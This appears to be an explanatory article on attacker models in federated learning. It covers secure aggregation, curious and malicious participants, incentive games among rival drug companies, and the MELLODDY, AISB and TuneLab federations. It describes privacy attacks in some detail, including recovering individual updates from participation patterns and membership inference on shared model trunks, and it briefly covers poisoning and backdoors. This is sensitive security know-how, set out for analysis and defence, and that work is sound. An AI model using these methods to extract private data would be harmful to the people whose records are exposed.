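# How attacker models change as federated learning systems grow and persist

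## What is federated learning, and what does an attacker model assume?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, called a participant or client, trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates and sends back an improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where the text people type could be used to train a keyboard to predict the next word, but much of it is too private to copy to a data centre. Hospitals, banks and government laboratories have since adopted the method for records they are not allowed to pool.

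Federated learning leaves data with the participants, which removes the obvious target for theft, a central data store. But an update is computed from private data and can reveal some of it, and bad updates can make the averaged model worse. How much either problem matters depends on who might attack and how. Security analysts record their assumptions about this in an attacker model.

### One round of training

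Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects participants from those that are available. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The selected participants download the current model and a training program.
3. Each participant trains the model on its own data.
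4. The server collects the updates and combines them, often without waiting for stragglers.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

The usual way of combining is a weighted average, which McMahan's team named federated averaging. Participant k trains on n_k records and ends up with model weights w_k. If n is the total number of records among the round's participants, the new model is

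w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Suppose three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 records, and one of the model's weights is 3.0 when the round begins. After local training, the weight is 2.0 at the first hospital, 3.0 at the second and 4.0 at the third. Averaging these values in proportion to each hospital's share of the records gives 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 4.0 = 3.5. Averaging the changes (−1, 0 and +1) in the same proportions gives +0.5, which also brings the weight to 3.5. A plain average would have left it at 3.0, but the third hospital's value counts most because that hospital has the most records. Real models often have millions of weights, and the same calculation applies to each.

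Google has recently moved away from this division of labour. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining federated learning by participants' control over their data, wherever the computing happens. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data to sealed areas of server hardware whose operator cannot read the contents. Most published attacks, however, concern the older arrangement, in which participants keep their data and send only updates.

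### Silos and devices

A cross-silo federation connects organisations, while a cross-device federation connects phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues say a cross-silo federation typically has 2 to 100 participants and a cross-device one can have up to ten billion. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives the same cross-silo range and says each organisation is expected to stay throughout training.

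Current examples are near the two ends of the range. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes three US nuclear security laboratories that train language models together, and a separate project that tuned a seven-billion-parameter model across four supercomputers in eight rounds. In groups this small, every member can take part in every round and knows who the others are.

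Google's keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning on a larger scale. For one Japanese language model, the company's older system used 6,500 phones per round over 3,000 rounds and 38 days. In that time, 35.5 million phones were available to its servers, and 8.5 million contributed at least once. Each round used about 0.02 per cent of the available phones. A server of this kind normally takes whichever suitable phones check in and keeps no list of named participants.

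### The parts of an attacker model

An attacker model has five parts: position, goal, knowledge, access and behaviour.

An attacker's position is where it sits in the system. Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020), in *Threats to Federated Learning*, separate insiders, meaning the server and the participants, from outsiders, who eavesdrop on the connection or use the finished model. They regard insiders as the stronger threat. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026), a paper on explaining the predictions of federated models, assumes different abilities for each position. An outsider can only query the deployed model. The server follows the rules and sees combined updates. Hostile participants can send manipulated updates but never see anyone else's.

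An attacker aims either to learn private information or to damage the model. The damage can make the model worse at everything or make it fail only in cases the attacker chooses.

An attacker's knowledge is what it can inspect. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) distinguish three grades in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*. A black-box attacker cannot look inside the model, a grey-box attacker has some version of it, possibly an old one, and a white-box attacker has the current round's version. Participants receive the model to train it, so a hostile participant is rarely a black-box attacker. It may or may not know which rule the server uses to combine updates.

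Access covers how many participants the attacker controls, whether they coordinate and how often the server selects them. Behaviour is the attacker's willingness to break the protocol. Two invented attackers show how the parts fit together:

| Part | A curious hospital | An operator of a phone farm |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Participant among ten | Participant among millions |
| Goal | Learn about other hospitals' patients | Make a keyboard suggest a certain brand |
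| Knowledge | Every version of the model | The versions that its phones receive |
| Access | One place, every round | 1,000 phones, occasional rounds |
| Behaviour | Follows the protocol | Breaks it at will |

### Curious, covert and malicious behaviour

The terms used to describe an attacker's behaviour come from secure multiparty computation, the branch of cryptography in which parties who distrust one another compute a joint result from their private inputs.

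An honest-but-curious attacker, also called passive or semi-honest, follows every instruction but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. For example, a hospital analyst might save each version of the shared model and compare them for traces of another hospital's patients. On the server's side, Daly, Eichner and colleagues consider an intruder who can store and study all incoming data but cannot change the running code. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, consider the honest-but-curious assumption suitable only where the parties essentially trust each other. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) goes further and treats the member organisations of a consortium as fully honest, because privacy regulation leaves them little incentive to cheat.

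A covert attacker cheats only if it is unlikely enough to be caught. A bank might alter its updates to extract information about a rival's customers while audits are rare, and stop once it could lose its membership if exposed. Aumann and Lindell, who introduced the category, define a deterrence factor as the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In their two-party protocol, one side prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives a factor of one half. Ten copies raise it to nine tenths. The protocol guarantees only this probability of detection, so a cheater who isn't caught may still learn the secret.

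A malicious, or active, attacker may depart from the protocol in any way, for instance by skipping the training and sending invented numbers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of multiparty protocols, states that it may also tamper with messages or collude with others. According to the UN handbook on privacy-preserving computation (2023), a malicious attacker differs from a covert one in having no motive to stay hidden.

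None of these labels specifies what the attacker wants. A faulty phone and a deliberate attacker can send the same bad update. *PoCoFL* (2026) proposes a way for the server to check updates against an agreed policy. It defines its adversary as any participant that deviates from that policy, whether compromised, faulty, negligent or malicious.

Li and colleagues would drop the terms "passive" and "active" because they think these describe phases of the process more than attackers. They argue that any participant can alter its model during training, and can only use the product before and after training. This is a fair point about what participants can do, but it does not settle what they are willing to do, which matters for any defence that works only against attackers who follow the rules.

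### Attacks on secrets and attacks on the model

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data. If the model concerns patients with a certain disease, a positive result reveals a diagnosis. An honest-but-curious participant can attempt it by watching how the model changes. Lyu and colleagues also describe a malicious version, in which the attacker breaks the protocol solely to gain this information, sending updates that make the model worse on the record in question. If another participant holds that record, their training corrects the model, and the correction reveals that the record is in the training data.

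Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through false data or false updates. In the example above, the first hospital holds only a tenth of the records, but it could lower the new average from 3.5 to 0.5 by reporting a weight of −28 instead of 2.0. An attacker can also use poisoning to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs. Avent and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and gets everything else right.

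Cryptography offers limited help against false data. Under the standard definition of security against malicious parties, which Aumann and Lindell set out, a corrupted party may replace its real input with a different one, even in the ideal case where a trusted third party does the computing. A protocol can therefore be provably secure against malicious parties and still include results from a hospital's made-up patient records in its average.

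Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record or one participant can change what is released, and systems usually achieve it by adding noise. Its main parameter, ε, sets that limit. Apart from a tiny allowance for failure, one participant's presence can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Google has trained more than thirty Gboard models with ε values from 0.994 to 13.69, according to Daly, Eichner and colleagues. These values allow factors of about 2.7 and nearly 900,000, so the formal guarantee at the upper end is weak. All of these guarantees also depend on the server adding the noise honestly.

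### How masks hide a single update

An individual update can reveal a lot about a user's data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of keyboard models with a separate parameter for each word, where the non-zero entries in a phone's update show which words its owner recently typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates in a round, and secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals this sum but no single update.

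It works by having participants agree on random numbers in pairs. One member of the pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. For the weighted average of the three hospitals, the server needs the sum of each update multiplied by its record count, that is, of −100, 0 and 600. Say the first and second hospitals agree on 250, the first and third on 700, and the second and third on 400. They then send:

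- First hospital: −100 + 250 + 700 = 850
- Second hospital: 0 − 250 + 400 = 150
- Third hospital: 600 − 700 − 400 = −500

The server adds 850, 150 and −500 and gets 500, which is also the sum of the true values. Dividing by 1,000 records gives the +0.5 found earlier. The real protocol draws its masks uniformly at random from a fixed range, and sums that pass the end of the range wrap around, like hours on a clock. This makes each masked value look random.

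If the third hospital loses its connection before sending, the masks of 700 and 400 stay in the total and make it wrong. Bonawitz's team therefore has participants share pieces of their masks with one another, so that the server can rebuild the missing ones. But if the server lists a hospital as missing when its update is only late, the server could remove the masks from that update. A second, private mask on every update prevents this, as long as enough participants refuse to help the server cheat.

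Pairing every participant with every other makes the server's work grow with the square of the number of participants. A later version described in *DisAgg* (2026) pairs each participant with only a limited set of neighbours. In both versions the server still sees the sum, so it learns that somebody typed a certain word, but not who.

### Number, openness and duration

As a federation develops, it may take in more participants, make joining easier and run for longer. These changes often happen together, but each can happen on its own.

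*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a phone system built at Google that already reached tens of millions of devices. Its participants were anonymous, but the system was not open to everyone, because it used Android's attestation mechanism to check that the device and app were genuine. This check does not stop someone from using a farm of genuine phones to steer a model, a danger the paper mentions and leaves aside. A small system can be more open than this, since a research project with twenty members may accept anyone who has an email address. Kotevska and colleagues likewise treat the question of who can connect as separate from what may leave a site and where the code may run. A system can also stay closed for a long time, as three laboratories could train together for ten years without admitting a fourth.

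Simple arithmetic shows how differently the three act on an attacker's opportunities. Suppose the server picks m of N participants evenly at random in each of T rounds, and the attacker controls a of them. On average the attacker then gets

T × m × a / N

turns. With the Gboard figures, a single phone gets 3,000 × 6,500 / 35.5 million, or about 0.55 turns in the whole run. (Google's selection was not in fact even, since phones that were available more often had better chances.) Doubling N halves the figure. Lax admission raises a: someone who enrols 1,000 phones gets about 550 turns, and security researchers call such posing as many participants a Sybil attack. Duration raises T, and it counts most where everyone takes part in every round. One member of a three-party consortium gets 8 turns in a run of 8 rounds and 3,000 in a run of 3,000, and each turn brings it another version of the model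 to study, even if it never breaks a rule.

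## Why do small federations assume that members follow the protocol?

A member that takes part in every round can send a false update each time. Analysts of small federations often exclude that possibility and study only what a curious member could learn. MELLODDY, a project in which ten competing drug companies trained models together from 2019 to 2022, is a well-documented example. Its security analysts explained why they expected no company to sabotage the others, but later work on competing participants gives reason to doubt part of their explanation.

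### Ten rivals and one shared trunk

MELLODDY's models predicted how small molecules behave in laboratory tests, called assays, so that chemists could choose which molecules to make. Its members included AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK, Janssen and Novartis, and the European Union and the industry funded it with €18 million, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery*. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the platform. The companies brought results on about 20 million compounds from more than 40,000 assays. Most of this data had no patent protection yet, and a rival who learned that a company was using a certain compound might work out that company's business strategy.

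The companies described molecules in the same way but wanted to predict different things. Every molecule entered the model as a fingerprint, a long row of numbers, mostly zeros, that records which chemical substructures it contains. The assays differed from company to company and were confidential. The designers therefore split the model into a common trunk, which turns a fingerprint into a set of useful features, and a private head for each company, which turns those features into predictions for its own assays. In the simplest version,

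h = σ(W₀x) and y_n = W_n h

Here x is the fingerprint, W₀ holds the trunk's weights, σ is a simple non-linear function and h is the resulting set of features. W_n is company n's head, and y_n holds its predictions.

In each round, every company trained the shared trunk and its own head on a batch of its own data. It updated its head locally and sent the server only the trunk's changes. The server added these up and returned the total, so all ten companies always had the same trunk. *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (Pejó, Remeli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trunk with 32,000 inputs and 6,000 units, for which each company sends and receives 192 million numbers per round. Secure aggregation hid the individual updates, and an extra mask, known to the companies but not to the server, hid the total from the server.

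All ten companies gained. The shared model was typically 4 per cent better than a company's own at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2 per cent better at estimating the strength of an effect. It also gave confident predictions for an approximately 10 per cent wider range of molecules.

### Two reasons to expect honesty

Oldenhof and colleagues consider only honest-but-curious attackers, for two reasons. First, auditors had checked the code that the companies and the server ran. Second, manipulated training data can reduce the manipulator's own accuracy more than anyone else's, so a company that needs a good model has no real incentive to poison it or plant a backdoor.

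*Collaborative Drug Discovery*, the project's published risk analysis, repeats the second reason and lists two risk sources, a participating company and the server. It leaves out:

- outsiders, such as the cloud provider, other drug companies and hackers
- poisoning
- free-riding, which means taking part while deliberately contributing little
- model architects and software designers who could tamper with the learning algorithm

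The analysts meant to demonstrate a method and did not claim to cover every risk. But their argument about incentives justifies only one of these omissions, poisoning by a member. It doesn't rule out attacks by a hacker, who may have no use for a drug-discovery model, or free-riding, since a free-rider wants a good model as much as anyone.

The code audit shows what the software does with the data it receives, but the companies prepared that data on their own premises, using a shared program that checked whether the values were plausible. A company could have entered false but plausible measurements, and the audited code would have trained on them. Even protocols secure against malicious parties do not prevent this. The assumption that no company poisoned the model therefore depends mainly on incentives.

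### What the film-rating game found

The evidence about incentives comes from Pejó, Tang and Biczók (2017), in *Together or Alone*. They model two organisations that want to train together and must each decide how strongly to protect their data. Player n's payoff is

u_n = B_n × b(θ_n, Φ_n) − C_n × c(p_n)

The function b measures the benefit of reducing the player's prediction error from θ_n when training alone to Φ_n when training together. The level of protection, p_n, runs from 0 to 1, and c is the privacy lost at that level. B_n and C_n are the weights the player gives to accuracy and privacy. The payoff does not include the other player's accuracy because the model excludes hostile aims by design.

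They tested the game on about a million film ratings by 6,040 people, divided between two players who trained a recommender system in turns. The players shared the table that described the films and kept the tables that described their own users private, much as MELLODDY's companies shared a trunk and kept their heads private. Each player could either withhold some of its ratings or add noise to them. With both methods, a player's accuracy depended more on its own level of protection than on the other player's. A sample of Netflix ratings gave similar results. The researchers inferred that a company that degraded its data to harm a competitor would harm itself more.

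This finding holds for two partners with similar amounts of data, but it covers only crude sabotage. Withholding ratings or blurring them at random makes a model worse in general, whereas a backdoor can leave its general accuracy almost unchanged. The players also had to use the model their degraded data produced, but a drug company could send false updates for the trunk and still train its private head on its real data.

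A participant may also benefit from sending a false update that reduces its own accuracy more than any rival's. Suppose the update lowers the sender's accuracy by two points and that of each of nine rivals by one point. That trade may be worthwhile if the sender values having nine weaker competitors more than two points of its own accuracy. Whether it does depends on the market, which the experiment did not model.

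MELLODDY's design limited what a company could gain or lose through crude sabotage. For each assay, a company could compare its own models with the shared ones on test data and use the best. A company that ruined the shared trunk would therefore lose only its gain from the collaboration, typically a few per cent. Its rivals could likewise drop a visibly damaged model, so the sabotage would do them little harm. The comparison would not detect a backdoor that left the test results unchanged.

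### When the cheat keeps a clean copy

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, reach the opposite conclusion by assuming that competitors want to hurt one another and can avoid hurting themselves. Suppose three firms want to know the average of their private values, which are 10, 12 and 14, so the true average is 12. The first firm adds 9 to its value and reports 19, so the server announces an average of 15. The first firm knows that its lie raised the average by 9 / 3 = 3, so it subtracts 3 and recovers 12, while its rivals are left with 15.

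In the general version, each of N players receives

(average squared error of the other players) − λ × (its own squared error)

where λ is the weight it places on its own accuracy. Because a player can subtract its own noise, adding more costs it nothing and makes its rivals' estimates worse. Rivals could ignore the shared average, but as long as the noise is finite they do better by giving it some weight, and that rewards still more noise. The authors prove that the game has no equilibrium with finite distortion, meaning no set of choices at which every player is content to stay. The shared average becomes useless.

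The result is less severe if lies have to be believable, which limits how much noise players can add. Every player then lies up to that limit, but their errors stay of the same order as under full honesty, so rivalry makes the collaboration worse without destroying it.

A real training run falls somewhere between the two games. A false update in the first round changes the model everyone starts from in the second, so its sender cannot simply subtract it at the end. For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues let players correct only for the noise they add in the last round. Their experiments with neural networks do not show how a company that needs the model would behave, because the payoff they record is the shared model's error minus any penalties, which leaves out the cheat's own need for accuracy. The claim that competitors would gain by cheating in a long federated run therefore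 rests on a simpler game and has not been measured.

The same authors propose a remedy. In each round, a player pays a penalty equal to a constant C times the squared distance between its update and the average update, and the other players share the money. In the averaging game, honesty is an equilibrium if

C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)

C must exceed 1/3 with three players but only 1/80 with ten, because each player's noise has less effect on a larger average. Honesty is therefore easier to enforce in a larger federation, provided the new members act independently. With two players the scheme fails because both are equally far from their average, so the payments cancel out.

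A test of the idea on a neural network treated the handwriting of each of 3,597 people as a separate participant and let a third of the participants add noise. When the penalty was high enough, they profited most by adding almost no noise. At a penalty strong enough to deter cheating, nine in ten honest participants paid less than 0.006 on the scale used for the model's error, while heavy noise raised that error by 0.042.

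Drug companies would find the scheme harder to use. Honest members with unusual data pay more, and much of what each company offers is unusual chemistry. If enough members collude, they can shift the average towards their false updates and pay less. The server must also measure how far each update is from the average, which MELLODDY's masks prevent.

### Free-riders and hijacked members

A free-rider wants everyone else to be honest. It may want to save the cost of preparing good data, or it may withhold its most valuable records for fear of a leak. *Together or Alone* considers a case where only one player cares about privacy and can protect it only by withholding ratings. That player's best choice is to share everything or not to collaborate at all. But in that setting, ratings withheld from the joint training are of no use to their owner. A drug company, by contrast, could accept a trunk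 trained mainly on nine other companies' data and then train its own head on the records it had withheld.

Catching a free-rider means measuring what each member adds. A common measure is the Shapley value, the average improvement a member brings when it joins each possible group of the others. For ten companies, an exact calculation needs a result for each of 1,024 possible groups, including the empty one. Oldenhof and colleagues note that this is often infeasible, and that secure aggregation makes any measurement harder because it hides individual contributions. The companies could calculate their own scores, but then someone would have to check that they reported them honestly.

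An intruder who hijacks a member company's systems can send updates in its name without sharing its interests. The intruder might work for a firm outside the federation, want a ransom or want the project to fail. The argument that a poisoner hurts itself does not apply to the intruder, because the damage falls on the hijacked company.

The mathematics of penalties has the same weakness. In a second version of their scheme, Dorner and colleagues replace payments with a noisier copy of the result for any player whose update looks suspicious. They later corrected their theorem after an attempt to formalise it with a language model exposed a missing assumption. The punishment works only on players who give enough weight to what the server sends back. A player who ignores it, such as an intruder with no use for the model, can add unlimited noise and ruin everyone else's estimates without losing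 anything.

Some official guidance for small federations does plan for members that break the protocol. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls* lists malicious or low-quality updates among the risks of even a starter deployment. It recommends giving each participant its own digital certificate, which the operator can revoke if an attacker takes over that participant. Revoking the certificate limits the damage once someone has noticed the intrusion.

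### Contracts, reputation and the chance of detection

Identified companies with lawyers and reputations often fit Aumann and Lindell's covert attacker better than either extreme. Suppose cheating brings such a company a gain G if it goes unnoticed and a loss L if the others detect it, which happens with probability ε. Cheating then pays on average when

(1 − ε) × G > ε × L

If the others catch half of all attempts, a loss larger than the gain is enough to deter. If they catch one in a hundred, the loss must be more than 99 times the gain. A contract can raise L through damages or expulsion. Reputation also raises L, and *Collaborative Drug Discovery* lists loss of trust and damage to reputation among the factors that deter a risk source. Neither contracts nor reputation can deter cheating if ε is zero.

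Cheating is harder to detect here than in Aumann and Lindell's protocol, where one party can open some of the other's work to check it. A drug company cannot show rivals its laboratory records without revealing the data that the federation is supposed to protect. With secure aggregation, nine companies might notice that the trunk has become worse, but they could not tell from the masked updates which of the ten had spoiled it. *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates* (2026) calls this conflict between hiding updates and checking their integrity a critical trade-off. Stronger protection against curious members weakens the deterrent against dishonest ones, unless the federation adds a way to check updates that it cannot read.

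### Repeated dealings and the last run

Companies that expect to work together again have more to lose by cheating. Say honest membership is worth 1 unit per training run, and after each run there is a probability δ that another will follow. A company expelled today then loses, on average,

L = δ / (1 − δ)

units of future benefit. Let a successful cheat be worth 3 units and the chance of detection be one half, so that deterrence requires L to exceed 3. If δ is 0.9, the loss is 9 and honesty pays. If δ is 0.5, the loss is only 1 and cheating pays.

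In the last run, δ is zero, so expulsion is no threat. This can also weaken the threat in earlier runs. If everyone expects cheating in the last run, a place in it is worth little, and the fear of losing that place does little to keep members honest in the run before. MELLODDY was planned to last three years with one run a year, so its members knew roughly when it would end. In the last of its three working phases, the companies trained on all their data and had none left for measuring accuracy, so a poisoner who wanted to avoid detection would have had its best opportunity then.

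Dealings outside the project can weaken this effect. Drug companies also meet in licensing deals, joint trials and later federations, so a firm caught cheating in the last run could still lose business elsewhere. But the other companies must know who cheated and recognise the firm when they meet it again. If an expelled member can return under a new name, it loses little by cheating, and repeated dealings no longer deter it.

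This reasoning applies standard game theory to federations, and neither game tests it. *Together or Alone* leaves repeated decisions to future work. In Dorner and colleagues' multi-round game, players fix their noise levels before training begins, so nobody can retaliate or leave when another player cheats.

### How recent drug-discovery networks admit members

The AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, run with the Berlin company Apheris, has grown by invitation and agreement. It began its first project in March 2025 with AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson (Apheris, *AlQuraishi lab's OpenFold3 to Be Fine-Tuned with Pharma Industry Data*, 2025). The project aimed to improve OpenFold3, a program from Columbia University that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October (Apheris, *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3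 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors*, 2025).

The five companies finished their joint training in under ten weeks. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, a company could enter a training cycle only once its computers, software installation and security approvals were ready. Each company examined Apheris' software before installing it. The members agreed on common standards and each checked its own records, so nobody examined another company's data centrally.

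The network now has nine members. Four of them, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, are training a second model, which predicts how tightly molecules bind to proteins. Three of the four took part in the first project, and AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen had both been in MELLODDY. Such repeated dealings could discourage cheating, although they are not evidence that anyone was tempted to cheat.

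Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* says that members own the resulting model under contract and that testers attack the models to check for leaks. It lists no safeguard against a member who sends false updates. It also names no attacker model, though Apheris' white paper *Privacy and Security* discusses threat models in general. The published protections fit an honest-but-curious member, much as MELLODDY's did.

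Lilly TuneLab is centred on a single company, Eli Lilly, which launched it in September 2025 to give selected biotechnology firms access to its drug-discovery models in return for training on their data. The first partners it named were Circle Pharma and insitro (Buntz, 2025, *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*). Some firms now join through the software company Revvity Signals, whose terms appear in *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026). Lilly reviews and approves each applicant and signs an agreement with it. A firm working on small molecules must contribute at least 1,000 experimental results a year, for example 200 molecules with five measurements each, and must disclose its experimental protocols. An outside company chosen by Lilly combines the updates and validates the new model before distributing it.

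The yearly minimum discourages the simplest free-riding, although a firm could meet it with old or uninformative results, since historical data counts. Validation may catch an update that makes the model worse overall. The security promises cover only confidentiality, and one is overstated. Revvity Signals says that sending back only updated models prevents other organisations from knowing about the training data, but researchers have identified individual training compounds from combined updates in a simulation of MELLODDY's design.

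Other closed federations plan for dishonest members from the start. FLUTE, a European project on prostate cancer whose data owners are hospitals and data hubs, builds on a platform that supports several attacker models. FLUTE's *Threat model and attacks* describes one model that treats every party as honest-but-curious and another that assumes only that at least 80 per cent of the parties, including the server, are honest. In a federation of nine hospitals and a server, the second model would allow for up to two dishonest parties.

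## What does a longer run give someone who only watches?

A participant can save every version of the shared model to study it while sending the same kind of messages as everyone else. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a server checking the size or direction of a passive attacker's updates would find nothing unusual. What the attacker learns depends on the number of rounds, who takes part in each one and how much the updates change between rounds.

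### Solving for hidden values

Suppose participants A, B and C hold the values 5, 3 and 4. Two of them take part in each round, and secure aggregation shows the server only their sum:

| Round | Participants | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 8 |
| 2 | B and C | 7 |
| 3 | A and C | 9 |

No single sum reveals a value, but the three sums together count every value twice, so A, B and C must add up to (8 + 7 + 9) / 2 = 12. Subtracting the 7 that B and C hold leaves 5 for A. Likewise, B has 12 − 9 = 3 and C has 12 − 8 = 4. The server has followed the protocol and secure aggregation has worked as designed in every round.

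So, Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, generalise this with a participation matrix, which has a row for each round and a column for each participant. An entry is 1 if the participant took part and 0 if not. The matrix for the example is

P = [1 1 0; 0 1 1; 1 0 1]

with semicolons between the rows. If x lists the participants' values and s lists the sums, then s = Px. The server knows s and P. With N participants, it can solve for every value once N of the rows are independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others.

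Random selection produces such rows quickly. If the server picks a fixed share of the participants at random each time, the probability that it can solve for everyone after N rounds is at least

1 − 2e^(−cN)

where c is a positive constant that depends on the share. The number of rounds needed therefore grows only in proportion to the number of participants. In a simulation with 120 participants, of whom 12 took part in each round, individual models became exposed after almost 120 rounds.

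By this reasoning, medium-sized federations are the most vulnerable. Fifty clinics that train ten at a time could complete 50 rounds within weeks, giving an observer as many sums as there are clinics. The Gboard run described earlier produced 3,000 sums, far too few to solve for the updates of 8.5 million phones. In a small consortium where everyone takes part in every round, all the rows are the same, so further rounds add no new equations.

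### When the updates keep changing

The calculation assumes that each participant's value stays the same, which So and colleagues call a worst case. In real training, a participant starts each round from a different model and often uses different records. If all the values in the example could change freely, the server would have three equations and six unknowns. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) describes the same obstacle when participants train together without a central server. Each step adds unknowns, so an attacker has to assume that some updates are similar.

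If the participants' values change only slightly between rounds, the calculation still gives approximately the right answer. Suppose B's value rises to 3.2 in round 2, and A and C have 4.9 and 4.1 in round 3. The sums are then 8, 7.2 and 9, and the same calculation gives 4.9, 3.1 and 4.1. Late in a long run, the shared model and the models that participants send back barely change.

So and colleagues tested the attack at this stage. Forty simulated participants, eight per round, trained a model to read handwritten digits. The attacker used the 40 rounds from round 260 onwards to find the individual models that best fitted the sums. The average error was 0.00172, measured as the squared distance between the true and estimated models divided by the squared size of the true one. By then, every participant's model is close to the shared one, which the server already has, so a small error in the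 whole model could still be large compared with the part that reflects a participant's own data.

An attacker may not need a list of who took part. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the participation matrix, which records who took part in each round, from the summed updates and summary counts, such as a phone training three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10. Operators collect such counts to check that training does not drain batteries. The method worked in simulations with up to thousands of participants. It estimates a participant's average update by treating changes in their updates as noise. The paper also allows the server to hold the model fixed, which is more than watching.

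### Keeping participants in fixed groups

To prevent this, So and colleagues divide participants into batches whose members always take part together or not at all. With eight participants and four places per round, the server could form four pairs and pick two pairs each time. However long the run, it could then work out at most the sum for each pair, not either member's value. The researchers prove that any selection scheme with this guarantee must group participants in this way.

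Batching limits the server to 6 possible sets of four participants instead of 70, and if one member of a batch is offline, the others can't take part either. If each participant is available 90 per cent of the time, a pair is available 81 per cent of the time and a batch of six only 53 per cent. This leaves fewer participants per round, which slows training.

So and colleagues measured the effect on a model that classifies small photographs, with 120 participants, 12 places per round and frequent dropouts:

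| Batch size | Sets to choose from | Accuracy with similar data | Accuracy with uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | about 10^16 | 64.64% | 45.20% |
| 3 | about 91,000 | 64.80% | 47.21% |
| 6 | 190 | 65.01% | 46.35% |
| 12 | 10 | 55.70% | 37.74% |

Batches of up to six don't reduce accuracy here, but batches of twelve reduce it a lot. The guarantee also depends on the batches staying intact. If one member of a pair leaves permanently and the other continues alone, the server can subtract the remaining member's value from the old sum.

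### Three attacks on MELLODDY's design

All ten companies in MELLODDY took part in every round, so there was no random selection. Pejó and colleagues, in the risk analysis *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, still found ways for a curious company to learn about the others' compounds. They simulated the project by splitting ChEMBL, a public database of compounds and their biological effects, among ten pretend companies that held between 256 and 68,359 compounds each. The attacks are forms of membership inference, so the attacker must already have a particular compound in mind.

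The first attack uses the trunk's activations, the feature values it computes for a compound. The attacker trains an imitation of the shared model on its own data, then trains a classifier to distinguish activations for compounds in the imitation's training data from activations for other compounds. To test whether a compound was used to train the real model, the attacker runs it through the real trunk and applies the classifier to the activations. The classifier was right 61.98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The attack needs only the finished trunk, so someone who bought the model later could also try it.

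In a second attack, the attacker examines the combined update from a single round. A compound's fingerprint has, on average, fewer than 70 non-zero positions out of 32,000, and training on the compound changes only the trunk weights attached to those positions. If more than half of the weights attached to every one of those positions have changed, the attacker concludes that somebody trained on the compound in that round.

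This gradient test was right 82.41 per cent of the time on equal numbers of batches with and without the compound. It never missed the compound, so it must have given false alarms on about 35 per cent of the batches without it. These can happen because several other compounds can together change all the weights that the test examines. In a real run, most batches would not contain the compound. If 50 out of 1,000 did, the attacker would get 50 correct alarms and about 330 false ones.

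Unlike the first two attacks, the third shows which company owns the compound. It compares rounds before and after a company leaves. The researchers chose a compound from the departing company's data and ran a membership test throughout training. They counted the results by epoch, a pass through the training data that takes many rounds. The test flagged the compound in 26 of the 30 epochs before the departure and in none of the 30 afterwards. If the departure had made no difference, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 4 in ten trillion.

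These counts come from one simulated departure. If the compound were made of common substructures, false alarms would probably continue after the company left and make the contrast less clear. The researchers caution that the attacks may perform differently on real company data. Still, the experiment shows how an attacker can reach a confident conclusion by combining many results from an unreliable test, without breaking any rules.

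The researchers found some simple defences. When participants set very small changes to zero before sending their updates, the gradient test did no better than guessing and the activation attack fell to 54.02 per cent. The model's accuracy rose from 70.84 to 73.42 per cent. The defence worked against these two attacks but might not stop a better one.

### What fixed membership hides

In the earlier example, if A, B and C all take part in every round, the server sees a sum of 12 each time and cannot tell how much came from whom. If C leaves, the sum falls to 8, so the server learns that C's value was 4. The server can make the same comparison when a new member joins or when a crashed computer causes a member to miss a few rounds. Pejó and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation prevents attribution only while the same companies take part throughout, and they recommend keeping the membership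 fixed during training.

Marchand, Loeb and colleagues (2023) later showed in *SRATTA* that even when membership is fixed, an honest-but-curious attacker can recover records from the combined models and sort them by owner. The attack works on models whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every input feeds into every neuron of that layer.

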